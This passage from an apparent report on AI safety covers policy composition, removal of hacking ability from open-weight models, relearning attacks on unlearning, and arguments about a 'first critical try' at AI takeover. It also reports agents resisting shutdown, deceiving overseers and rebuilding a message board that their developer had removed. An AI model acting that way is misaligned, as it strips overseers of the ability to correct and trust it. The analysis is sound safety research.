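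The model also stayed within limits looser than any in its data, where a simpler imitation method either broke the limit or lost much of its reward. Looser limits are easier to meet, however, because a robot that carries on as before still satisfies them, and late requirements more often tighten a limit. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no rigorous safety guarantee and that avoiding every violation is still difficult. Yao and colleagues give a bound on the excess cost, but only for the range of limits chosen for training, and their strictest test still allowed a cost of 10. These methods are therefore better suited to harms that people will tolerate in small numbers than to harms that must never happen.

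### Switching between an old controller and a new one

An adjustable limit doesn't help if the new constraint is of a different kind, but the developer may be able to obtain a second policy that satisfies it. *Blending Controllers via Multi-Objective Bandits* (Gohari, Djeumou and colleagues, 2020) suggests blending this new policy with the outdated learned one. The old policy presumably still does the job better, so the developer would want to keep using it where it is safe.

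Their algorithm learns when to use each controller. At every step, it predicts each controller's performance and safety scores, calculates the most it could lose on either score by choosing each one, and picks the controller with the smaller maximum loss. Suppose controller A scores 0 for performance and 1 for safety, while B scores 2 for performance and 0 for safety. Choosing A loses 2 points of performance and choosing B loses 1 point of safety, so the algorithm picks B, the less safe controller.

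Gohari and colleagues proved that, over time, the algorithm does as well on average as an expert who never picks a controller that is worse on both measures. This guarantee is weak for anyone who must meet a safety limit, because whenever the old controller performs better and the new one is safer, neither is worse on both measures, so the expert may choose the old one every time.

The experiments blended a high-performing controller with a safe one in three simulated tasks. They did not test an outdated controller against a new constraint. The blend's average cost was lower than the high-performing controller's but higher than the safe controller's. If the new limit is 25 and the safe controller only just meets it, such a blend exceeds the limit.

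### Mixing in a certified controller as risk rises

AutoSafe gives safety the last word. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, combine the action of a learned policy with that of a certified controller, which engineers design from a model of the physics so that it provably keeps the modelled system inside a safe region. The robot carries out

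$$a = (1-\lambda)\,a_{\text{learned}} + \lambda\,a_{\text{safe}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{e^{p(1-\Delta)}-1}{e^{p}-1}$$

Here Δ is the remaining safety margin, which is 1 well inside the safe region and 0 at its boundary. The learned policy has full control when Δ is 1, and the certified controller has full control when Δ is 0. The system learns p, which sets how late the handover comes. With half the margin left, the certified controller has 38% of the control if p is 1, about 8% if p is 5, and almost none if p is 25.

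The average of two safe actions can be unsafe. If a car can pass a tree by steering left or right, averaging the two steers it into the tree. AutoSafe protects against such cases by having the certified controller take over completely at the boundary, so this protection depends on where engineers draw the boundary. The table shows the results in two simulated tasks when Cao and colleagues moved the takeover further inside the safe region. A higher return means better performance, and violations are averages over five training runs.

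| Extra margin | Flying robot: return | Flying robot: violations | Walking robot: return | Walking robot: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 498 | 1.0 | 3,485 | 1.0 |
| 0.25 | 564 | 0.2 | 2,550 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 741 | 0 | 2,015 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 694 | 0 | 1,479 | 0 |
| 1 (certified controller alone) | 10 | 0 | 1,417 | 0 |

In the paper's main comparison, AutoSafe had no violations in any of four tasks, with the margin set to 0.5 for the flying and walking robots. Removing the last violations reduced the walking robot's return by 42%. Mixing the certified controller with the learned policy is still worthwhile, because the certified controller alone was very poor at flying to the target. The mixture also did far better than an abrupt switch between the same two components, which scored 17.5 and had 50 violations with the flying robot at the same margin. Cao and colleagues attribute the switch's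 poor results to the certified controller's frequent takeovers, which gave the learned policy little information about how to avoid the next one.

AutoSafe can handle some constraints that change during use. In one test, two moving obstacles kept shrinking the space in which a cart could balance a pole, and the system used a formula to recalculate its safe region as they moved. The type of constraint stayed the same throughout. For a new type, engineers would have to design a new certified controller, and the learned policy would still need to train alongside it, though AutoSafe would make that training safer.

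### Combining learned values with "and", "or" and "not"

Logical composition comes closest to the original hope of no further training. Many learned policies choose actions by their values, which estimate the total future reward after each action. *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Leahy, Mann and Serlin, 2023) combines the values from separate tasks. Its example is a truck that usually needs the shortest route, but must also avoid certain neighbourhoods when carrying hazardous materials.

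For tasks A and B, the rules are

$$Q_{A\text{ and }B} = \min(Q_A, Q_B), \qquad Q_{A\text{ or }B} = \max(Q_A, Q_B)$$

$$Q_{\text{not }A} = Q_{\text{best}} + Q_{\text{worst}} - Q_A$$

where the best and worst values come from two extra tasks, one that rewards every destination and one that rewards none. If those values are 10 and 0, an action worth 8 for reaching a red object is worth 2 for reaching something that isn't red. The method keeps a separate value for each possible destination, applies the rules to each, and then takes the action with the highest result. Four properties of a destination allow 2¹⁶ = 65,536 different logical combinations, so the saving in training can be enormous.

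These rules came from earlier work that considered only where the agent ends up. Leahy and colleagues added penalties for what it passes through on the way, each C times as large as the one before. If an ordinary step has a penalty of 0.1 and C is 50, a step through an unwanted area has a penalty of 5 and a step through a forbidden one has a penalty of 250. In effect, the agent will take up to C extra steps to avoid one bad step.

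They proved that combining the values gives the same behaviour as training on the combined task, provided that:

- the values for each task are already the best possible
- every action always has the same effect
- the tasks differ only in their rewards
- at least one destination satisfies both tasks.

Those conditions are enough if the aim is to pass through as few unwanted areas as possible, all counted equally. But most safety requirements need certain areas to be strictly forbidden, and the conditions don't guarantee this works, because an agent that combines two separately trained prohibitions can move back and forth forever.

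Leahy and colleagues offer two ways to restore the guarantee. The developer can train for each set of prohibitions that somebody may want to enforce together, but then any constraint wanted at deployment "must be known and trained in advance". Alternatively, the developer can store extra routes for every set of areas that the agent may have to cross. With 20 areas there are more than a million such sets, so this is practical only if the developer knows that few of them matter. In their experiments, the method often worked without either precaution.

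### Why two good policies can make a bad one

The combination can fail. For example, learned policy A avoids water and policy B avoids fire. Going left leads to two exits, one through water and one through fire. Going right leads to a third exit by a longer path with neither. A and B each value left at 1, because each can take the exit the other avoids, and right at 0.9. The combination therefore goes left, where it must pass through water or fire to exit.

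An agent that chooses the action with the highest minimum compares min(1, 1) = 1 for left with min(0.9, 0.9) = 0.9 for right. It goes left, where no exit satisfies both requirements.

Both values are correct. Left is worth 1 to A because A would go on to leave through the fire, and 1 to B because B would leave through the water. Each value is the reward for going left and then following that one policy to the end. The combined agent follows neither, so its prospects can be worse than both numbers. If a forbidden exit is worth 0, the correct calculation takes the minimum for each exit before choosing between exits:

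$$\max_{e}\,\min\big(q_A(e),\,q_B(e)\big) = 0 \;\le\; 1 = \min\big(\max_{e} q_A(e),\ \max_{e} q_B(e)\big)$$

where q is the value of leaving by exit e. The right-hand side can never be smaller than the left, so the simple rule can overrate an action but never underrate it. For a safety requirement, that is the dangerous direction.

Leahy and colleagues' method would solve this example, because it keeps a separate value for each exit. It would also penalise A a little for crossing fire and B for crossing water, which favours a completely clear path. But the agent would loop forever if both left-hand routes led to the same exit and the path on the right crossed two harmless areas that also carried the small penalty. Both policies would then give left a higher value, because it crosses only one such area. At the fork, A's values rule out the water and B's rule out the fire. Turning back still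 has a high value under both policies, because A's value assumes the agent will return to the fork and cross the fire, while B's assumes it will return and cross the water. The agent therefore turns back, finds that left again has the highest minimum value across the two policies, and repeats the loop.

The loop keeps the agent out of the water and the fire, but a robot stuck in it would never deliver its medicine. To discover this problem, a developer has to test A and B together, because testing each one separately, however thoroughly, would not reveal it.

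### Two shields that forbid every action

Shields have the same problem. Suppose one shield stops a car from hitting the vehicle in front, and another stops it from braking so hard that the lorry behind hits it. If the first shield permits only hard braking at a moment when the second forbids it, the car has no permitted action, even if each shield has been proven to always leave it one when used alone.

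The front shield let the car get this close because the car would still be able to brake hard. That was true until the developer added the rear shield. To restore the guarantee, engineers have to calculate one safe region for both constraints. They can start with the situations that both shields classify as safe, delete any from which no action that both shields permit leads to a situation still in the set, and repeat until there are none left to delete. This requires a model of how the car and the lorry move, but not retraining the car's learned policy. If no situations remain, no controller can guarantee both constraints.

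Cao and colleagues had a similar difficulty with a filter they built for comparison. It enforced each safety constraint separately, along with the motor limits, and near the safety boundary it often found no action that satisfied them all. With the walking robot, the filter had about 17,500 violations, compared with fewer than one for the abrupt switch to a certified controller. They note that more tuning might have improved the filter.

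### Choosing from a library of written policies

A chatbot has no map of hazards such as water and fire, so developers of language models are more likely to reuse written policies than values. In *RePolicy*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to judge from records of AI agents' actions whether the agents behaved safely. The model receives short descriptions of the policies in a library and requests the full text of up to five that seem to apply before giving its verdict. Choosing the wrong policy can lead to the wrong verdict, because an action that is fine in a personal workspace might need approval on a shared system.

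The main library held 30 written policies with 358 clauses. On six collections of agent records, RePolicy averaged an F1 score of 88.2% for detecting unsafe behaviour, compared with 84.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of 19 other systems. Training on worked examples produced most of the improvement over the original model, raising the score from 58.5% to 87.0%. A version that was later trained by reinforcement learning without choosing policy texts scored 85.8%, so choosing them seems to add about two points.

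Reinforcement learning also raised the share of cases in which the model picked the right text, from about 94.4% to 98.5%. A case counted as correct if the right text was among those the model requested, and the average number requested rose from 1.9 to 3.2, so some of the gain may come from asking for more texts. The model rarely asked for decoys, which suggests the extra requests were not random.

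A developer could add a late requirement to such a library by writing one more text. But RePolicy assumes that the library already contains a suitable text with a clear scope. Its experiments used fixed libraries of at most 50 texts, and each training record had one correct answer. Jiang and colleagues leave open what to do when the relevant text is missing, or when several texts apply together or conflict. Applying several texts at once is hard even for a model that is given the right ones. The accuracy of gpt-oss-safeguard on that task was under 50%. RePolicy also judges only finished records, so a developer would need another way to stop a harmful action in time.

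### Merging language models

A more ambitious idea is to merge two language models, each trained for a different safety aim. The developer could average their weights, or run both models and combine their probabilities for each next word. Neither method guarantees that the result keeps both kinds of good behaviour.

Averaging two models' weights can fail even if the models behave identically. For example, a tiny model that multiplies its input by one weight and then by another returns the input unchanged whether the weights are 1 and 1 or −1 and −1. Averaging those two versions gives weights of 0 and 0, so the resulting model always returns zero. Averaging is less likely to fail this badly when both models were fine-tuned from the same original, because their weights are still close together. But it could still remove a safety behaviour that depends on a precise combination of weights.

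Averaging two models' probabilities weakens a refusal by either one. If one model gives a dangerous continuation a probability of 0.1% and the other gives it 60%, the average is about 30%. Multiplying the probabilities works more like requiring a high probability from both models. If the only alternative is a refusal, the dangerous continuation falls to about 0.15% after rescaling.

Multiplication can still fail in the same way as the choice between left and right. An opening phrase may be likely under both models, but each would finish the sentence differently, and every possible ending is unlikely under at least one of them. The merged model has already written the opening by the time this conflict appears.

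The mixed results from Yao and colleagues' weighted robots are another reason for caution, though they provide little direct evidence about language models. A developer that merges two models should treat the result as a new model and repeat the safety tests for both aims, including prompts that involve both at once.

### Which late requirements composition can meet

Combining existing policies can meet a requirement that sets a new limit on something the system already measures, or that combines things it already distinguishes in a new way. The hospital's request to avoid wet floors and patients together could plausibly be met this way, as could a legislature's decision to halve the permitted number of speed violations. The exact limit can be knowable only after deployment and still be easy to meet, as with the adjustable timer for chatbot reminders.

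Combining existing components can't add new concepts. Like a monitor, the combination can't treat two conversations differently if every component scores them the same. To tell them apart, someone has to train a new component or write a text describing the difference for a model that can already recognise it.

Composition is potentially the fastest of the four approaches. Changing a limit or taking a minimum requires no new training, although testing the result still takes time. Composition loses this advantage if a component is missing, because the developer first has to train or design it.

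Reusing and combining existing policies applies only to systems that already have the right parts, and most of the evidence comes from simulated robots with short lists of constraints. A chatbot trained without an adjustable limit can't gain one this way.

Regressions are hard to predict because components that work well separately can cause them when combined. A developer may need to test every pair of components that can be active together, as well as some larger groups.

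These methods differ in how much they guarantee. Leahy and colleagues' theorems are exact, but they require optimal values and a deterministic environment. AutoSafe relies on a model of the physics, and merged language models have no guarantee, only test results.

A developer who changed only a limit or a rule for combining values can easily reverse the change, because the original components are untouched. With AutoSafe, the learned policy keeps training under the new constraint, so the developer also needs a copy of the old weights.

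## Releases that cannot be corrected later

Retraining, monitors, composition and edits to a constitution all depend on somebody still being able to change the system when a late requirement is discovered, and on people being able to respond after the first serious failure. The first condition fails once people have downloaded a model's weights. It is more disputed whether a very capable model's first serious failure could leave people unable to respond.

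### Collingridge's dilemma

Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, described the problem as a general dilemma about technology. While a technology is new, people can easily change it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, control has become "costly and slow".

Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that people can correct cheaply, instead of relying on better forecasts. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list several of his suggestions, such as keeping alternatives available and preferring options with low fixed costs. He also favoured technologies that are insensitive to error, meaning that people can find and fix a mistake quickly and lose little from it.

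A simple calculation shows why correction matters so much. If a flaw causes h harms a week, the total is

$$\text{harm} = h\,(t_{\text{find}} + t_{\text{fix}})$$

where the two times are how long people take to discover the flaw and then to remove it. Suppose a chatbot causes 10 serious harms a week and its developer discovers the flaw after four weeks. If the developer runs the model itself and repairs it in one more week, the flaw causes 50 harms. If people have downloaded the model and go on using their copies for two years after the discovery, it causes 10 × (4 + 104) = 1,080. Better testing before release would help in both cases, but it can't close this gap for a strictly late requirement.

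*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that history refutes the most extreme form of the dilemma. Rich democracies have controlled many technological risks since the 1970s, often because a new technology caused harm in a familiar way, as when a new kind of engine emits known pollutants. Civil aviation and nuclear power caused harm in less predictable ways, but a few competent organisations ran them and built in several layers of protection.

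According to the article, letting regulation lag behind and then catch up counts as a success only if there is no sudden collapse or irreversible damage along the way. The article also lists risks that remain hard to manage, including those that depend on how people respond to a technology and those that come from broad, loosely defined capabilities. A general-purpose chatbot poses both kinds of risk.

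*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) questions the dilemma's assumptions about timing, knowledge and who has the power to act. Chatbots give some reason to doubt the assumption about timing. Developers replace them every few months, so what people learn late about one version is available early for the next. Genus and Stirling report the objection that Collingridge separated technology too sharply from society, and add that he never explained how to decide who counts as affected. These are good objections to treating the dilemma as a law of history, but they do little to weaken Collingridge's advice, which matters most where a mistake would be permanent.

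### Copies that nobody can recall

Collingridge recommended technologies that are easy to correct later, and published weights are close to the opposite. If a developer learns in March that its model helps stalkers find their victims, it can train the April version to refuse. It can also ask websites to stop offering the March version, and legislators can punish people who misuse it. None of this changes the copies people have already downloaded, so the new requirement applies only to future versions.

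That permanence is also the main attraction of open weights. *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that an AI can truly belong to its user only if the user has the weights. A developer that can correct a model remotely can also make it worse or withdraw it from someone who depends on it, but nobody can do either to a downloaded copy.

The developer can still try to find out before release what other people could turn the model into. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, did this for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss. They trained it to be as capable as possible at hacking and at biological tasks related to creating threats, and gave it web browsing for the biological tasks. The trained model was still weaker than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its High threshold in both fields. It might have slightly increased what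 people could do in biology beyond what other open models already allowed. The findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. Such testing is a sensible substitute for later correction, but it measures only what the best training methods of 2025 could achieve, and people will still have copies of the model when better methods are developed.

### Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer can also try to remove a dangerous ability before release. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched in October 2026 and planned to publish the weights for by 4 November. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the company removed hacking material from the training text and the reinforcement-learning tasks while keeping general coding skills. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws,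 the released model solved 81.0% of tasks, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without this removal step.

The share of tasks the model failed therefore doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but it remained a capable hacker. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives success rates of 33.3% for its predecessor, K3, and 85.7% for an open model from Moonshot's rival DeepSeek. Moonshot said it did not want to release an open model that was better at hacking than existing ones. By these figures, the version without the removal would have been better than DeepSeek's model, but the released version was not. Staying below the best existing open model limits how much a release adds to existing danger, but that limit loosens every time a rival publishes a stronger one.

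K3's weights were already public, as The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports, so Moonshot could not apply the new precaution to existing copies. This matters little because K3 is much worse at hacking than its successor. How easily someone could train the missing ability back into K3.1 Pro matters more.

### Whether removed knowledge stays removed

Whether knowledge stays removed from a released model depends largely on when the developer removes it. "Unlearning" methods usually start from a finished model and train it to lose knowledge of a subject. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, cites the finding that these methods mostly hide knowledge, much as ordinary safety training does. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites tests in which further training recovered more than 88% of the knowledge that leading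 methods had supposedly removed.

Leaving the material out of the training data works better than making a model unlearn it afterwards. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered material related to biological threats out of the text they used to train models with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable weights). They used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents, and in one version a classifier then checked some of them. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material, over ten times as much as models treated with the unlearning methods used for comparison. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

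O'Brien and colleagues say that this isn't a very large amount of training. Someone able to run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They think good data may be the real obstacle, since the comparatively harmless biological data and tests they used had cost more than $200,000 to make. Filtering also has a simpler weakness. A model can use dangerous information it never learned if somebody puts it in the prompt. An additional safeguard helped, but no model withstood further training combined with documents supplied in the prompt.

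Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to strengthen filtering by also training against the unwanted subject. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in. After every 50 ordinary training steps on filtered text, they took one step on medical documents with the sign reversed, so that the model became worse at predicting them:

$$\theta' = \theta + c\,\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{medical}}(\theta)$$

Here c sets how strong the suppression is. Glarou and Jaggi then simulated an attack by training each model on medical articles until it predicted them as well as an unfiltered model did. The table shows how many tokens this took, in millions.

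| Method | 113M parameters | 224M | 521M | 1,030M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Filtering individual tokens | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Unlearning after training | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Filtering plus suppression | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, suppression multiplied the attacker's work by about 20. The trend with size is also encouraging, although Glarou and Jaggi changed some settings for the largest models, so the last column isn't strictly comparable with the others. The protection is still weak in absolute terms, because two million tokens is roughly the length of sixteen novels and about 0.01% of the model's original training text.

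Filtering alone failed here after 100,000 tokens, but O'Brien and colleagues, whose filtered models withstood 300 million, measured something different. They asked multiple-choice questions about a narrow field. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical prose, which it can improve partly by picking up vocabulary and style. They also tested medical questions, and their suppressed model stayed worse than the filtered one on these throughout a longer attack. The two studies also used models of different sizes and subjects of different breadth.

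Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, likewise found filtering more durable than unlearning. In their largest models (1.8 billion parameters), an attacker needed 13 times as many tokens to undo the best form of filtering as to undo unlearning. Removal before training therefore seems to delay attackers, but nobody should treat it as permanent.

It is unclear how much of this evidence applies to Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with more post-training. If the removal affected only that later stage, the model still has whatever K3 learned about hacking from its original training text. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, trained their models from scratch. An attacker would also have to recover less than ten percentage points. Training the released model on hacking tasks would test this directly, by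 showing how much training it takes to bring the model back to 90.5%.

Filtering also can't help with a hazard that nobody has identified, because the developer has to know what to filter. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge but not for tendencies such as producing toxic text. Sycophancy is also a tendency, so removing a few documents would probably not have prevented the harm that sycophancy caused.

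### Iterative deployment and the first critical try

Even a model that stays on its developer's servers might cause a failure that nobody can correct. OpenAI and other developers have long defended iterative deployment, which means releasing systems gradually and learning from each one. The case for it has four premises:

1. Real use reveals problems that tests miss.
2. Early systems are weak enough for people to survive their failures.
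3. Lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones.
4. Developers apply those lessons before they build something much stronger.

OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update is a good example of a safety requirement discovered after deployment. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and added a test that should protect users of later models.

Critics of this view accept that such learning happens but deny that it can continue indefinitely. Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, argues that people will have to align a very powerful AI on the "first critical try". He does not say the problem is impossible. He compares it to neural networks, which relied on a fragile component for decades until researchers found a simpler one that worked much better. He expects people to face the critical try with a similarly fragile solution, because they won't have had decades of failures to learn from.

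Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) makes the idea more precise. The critical point, if there is one, comes when AI systems first gain a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if they try. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Some AI system, or group of systems, will reach that point.
2. If it is misaligned and uses its advantage, nobody will be able to correct it afterwards.
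3. All earlier evidence comes from systems that could not have succeeded, so a misaligned one had reason to behave well.

The safeguards must therefore work the first time under conditions that no one has tested.

Several researchers have replied that this understates how much people can learn beforehand. *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* quotes some of them. Paul Christiano distinguishes having to succeed on the critical try from being unable to learn how beforehand, and expects experiments to teach people a lot. Sam Marks suggests that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers a chance to see the problem and work on it. Carlsmith adds that people sometimes get complicated things, such as the moon landing, right on the first attempt by practising in similar situations where less is at stake.

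Yudkowsky's side has a good answer to each of these points. Practice works only if it resembles the real situation, and it has to leave out the ability to take over. Developers who train away each clumsy deception may be selecting for deceptions they can't see, much as Google's accidental penalty produced more silent shortcuts. Evaluation awareness strengthens the doubt about practice, since a model that recognises tests could also distinguish practice from a real opportunity to take over.

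Suppose a critical deployment today had a 50% chance of failing, with 40 percentage points coming from flaws that weaker systems also show and 10 from flaws that appear only once a system could take over. If each of ten earlier releases lets developers halve the remaining risk from the first group, the 40 points shrink to about 0.04, but the other 10 remain. Supporters of iterative deployment think the risk from flaws that appear only later is small or that research can expose it, while critics think it makes up most of the total.

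Both sides can also cite the break-in at Hugging Face. The failure was survivable and led to better monitoring, as the supporters would predict. But OpenAI restarted the evaluation despite earlier warnings, which counts against the premise that developers apply lessons in time.

The supporters' best response may be to avoid the critical point by never putting one system in a position to take over. Failures would then stay correctable, and no one would have to be right the first time. This becomes harder if many systems do important work throughout the economy and could act together. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes something less ambitious for early systems of this kind. Developers would accept that they may build a misaligned model and give top priority to safeguards for catching and correcting it. The proposal works only if they catch the model before it can prevent correction.

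### Corrigibility

A system is corrigible if it accepts correction from the people responsible for it. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) lists four requirements. The system should tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to change it or shut it down. It should not deceive or manipulate its programmers. It should repair safety measures such as an off switch, or at least report that they have broken. It should also preserve these properties in any new system it builds.

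Their central example shows why this is difficult. An agent acts to maximise its expected score. It scores Uₙ if it keeps working and Uₛ if somebody presses the off switch and it shuts down. Suppose Uₙ is 10, Uₛ is 0, and there is a 30% chance that somebody will press the switch. If the agent leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.7 × 10 = 7. If it can disable the switch for a penalty of 1, its expected score is 10 − 1 = 9. Even an agent with no fear of death would therefore disable the switch, because it can't finish its task once it is off. Raising Uₛ to 20 would create the opposite problem, because the agent would then try to get itself shut down.

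One proposal adds a correction to the score for shutting down, so that both outcomes are worth the same:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}[U_n \mid \text{not pressed}] - \mathbb{E}[U_s \mid \text{pressed}]$$

In the example, θ is 10. Leaving the switch alone is now worth 10 and disabling it is worth 9, so the agent leaves it alone. But if the switch breaks, the agent won't give up even 0.1 to repair it, because it values a working switch no more than a broken one. Soares and colleagues concluded that no proposal they examined met all their conditions.

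Today's language models don't calculate a score in this way, so the argument doesn't show that they will resist correction. But it is a reason to watch for agents undoing corrections when developers have trained them hard to finish tasks. When OpenAI's security team rebuilt the software behind the agents' message board, the agents set up a new board the same day, which undid the correction whether or not they cared about being corrected.

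Every response to a late requirement depends on some degree of corrigibility. A model without it could behave well during retraining only to avoid further changes, route its work around a monitor, or ignore a new rule in its prompt. A developer can't train a model to follow a strictly late requirement before that requirement exists, but can train it to accept new requirements. Developers therefore need to identify corrigibility as a requirement before deployment.

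Corrigibility also raises the question of who should be able to correct a model. Anyone who downloads a model can change it, including an attacker. The developer of an open model therefore wants it to resist certain changes, which Glarou and Jaggi tried to achieve. The developer of a hosted model wants it to be easy to change, so a technique that serves one goal can defeat the other.

### Rules that require or reward correction

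Some regulators now expect a developer to plan for correction before it sells a product. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that assess job applicants, to collect and analyse data on how each system performs throughout its lifetime. The plan for this post-market monitoring forms part of the system's technical documentation. If a system turns out not to comply, the provider must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Providers must also report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them.

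These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2027 for most high-risk systems and to August 2028 for those built into products such as machinery. Most chat assistants don't count as high-risk. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty, already in force, to track and report serious incidents.

A company that significantly changes a medical device approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally needs a new review. This is another obstacle to correction, because it discourages companies from improving software that learns from data. A change in the law in December 2022 addressed this by letting a company submit a predetermined change control plan with its original application. The plan describes the changes the company expects to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits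 and risks. The FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI software in December 2024.

For example, the maker of software that detects strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it for new scanners, and promise to release each update only if it still finds at least 95% of strokes in a fixed set of test scans. If the agency approves the plan, the maker can release these updates without asking again. Under a similar provision in the AI Act, changes that a provider specified in the original assessment don't require a new assessment.

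These plans are optional in the United States, and they speed up only the corrections that a company foresaw. If doctors discover that the software misleads them in a way nobody considered, the fix may fall outside the plan and need its own review. Post-market monitoring is better suited to such surprises because it doesn't require anyone to have predicted the problem. But it can't restore a provider's control over copies that other people hold. The provider of an open model can stop distributing it and publish a corrected version, but users decide whether to switch.
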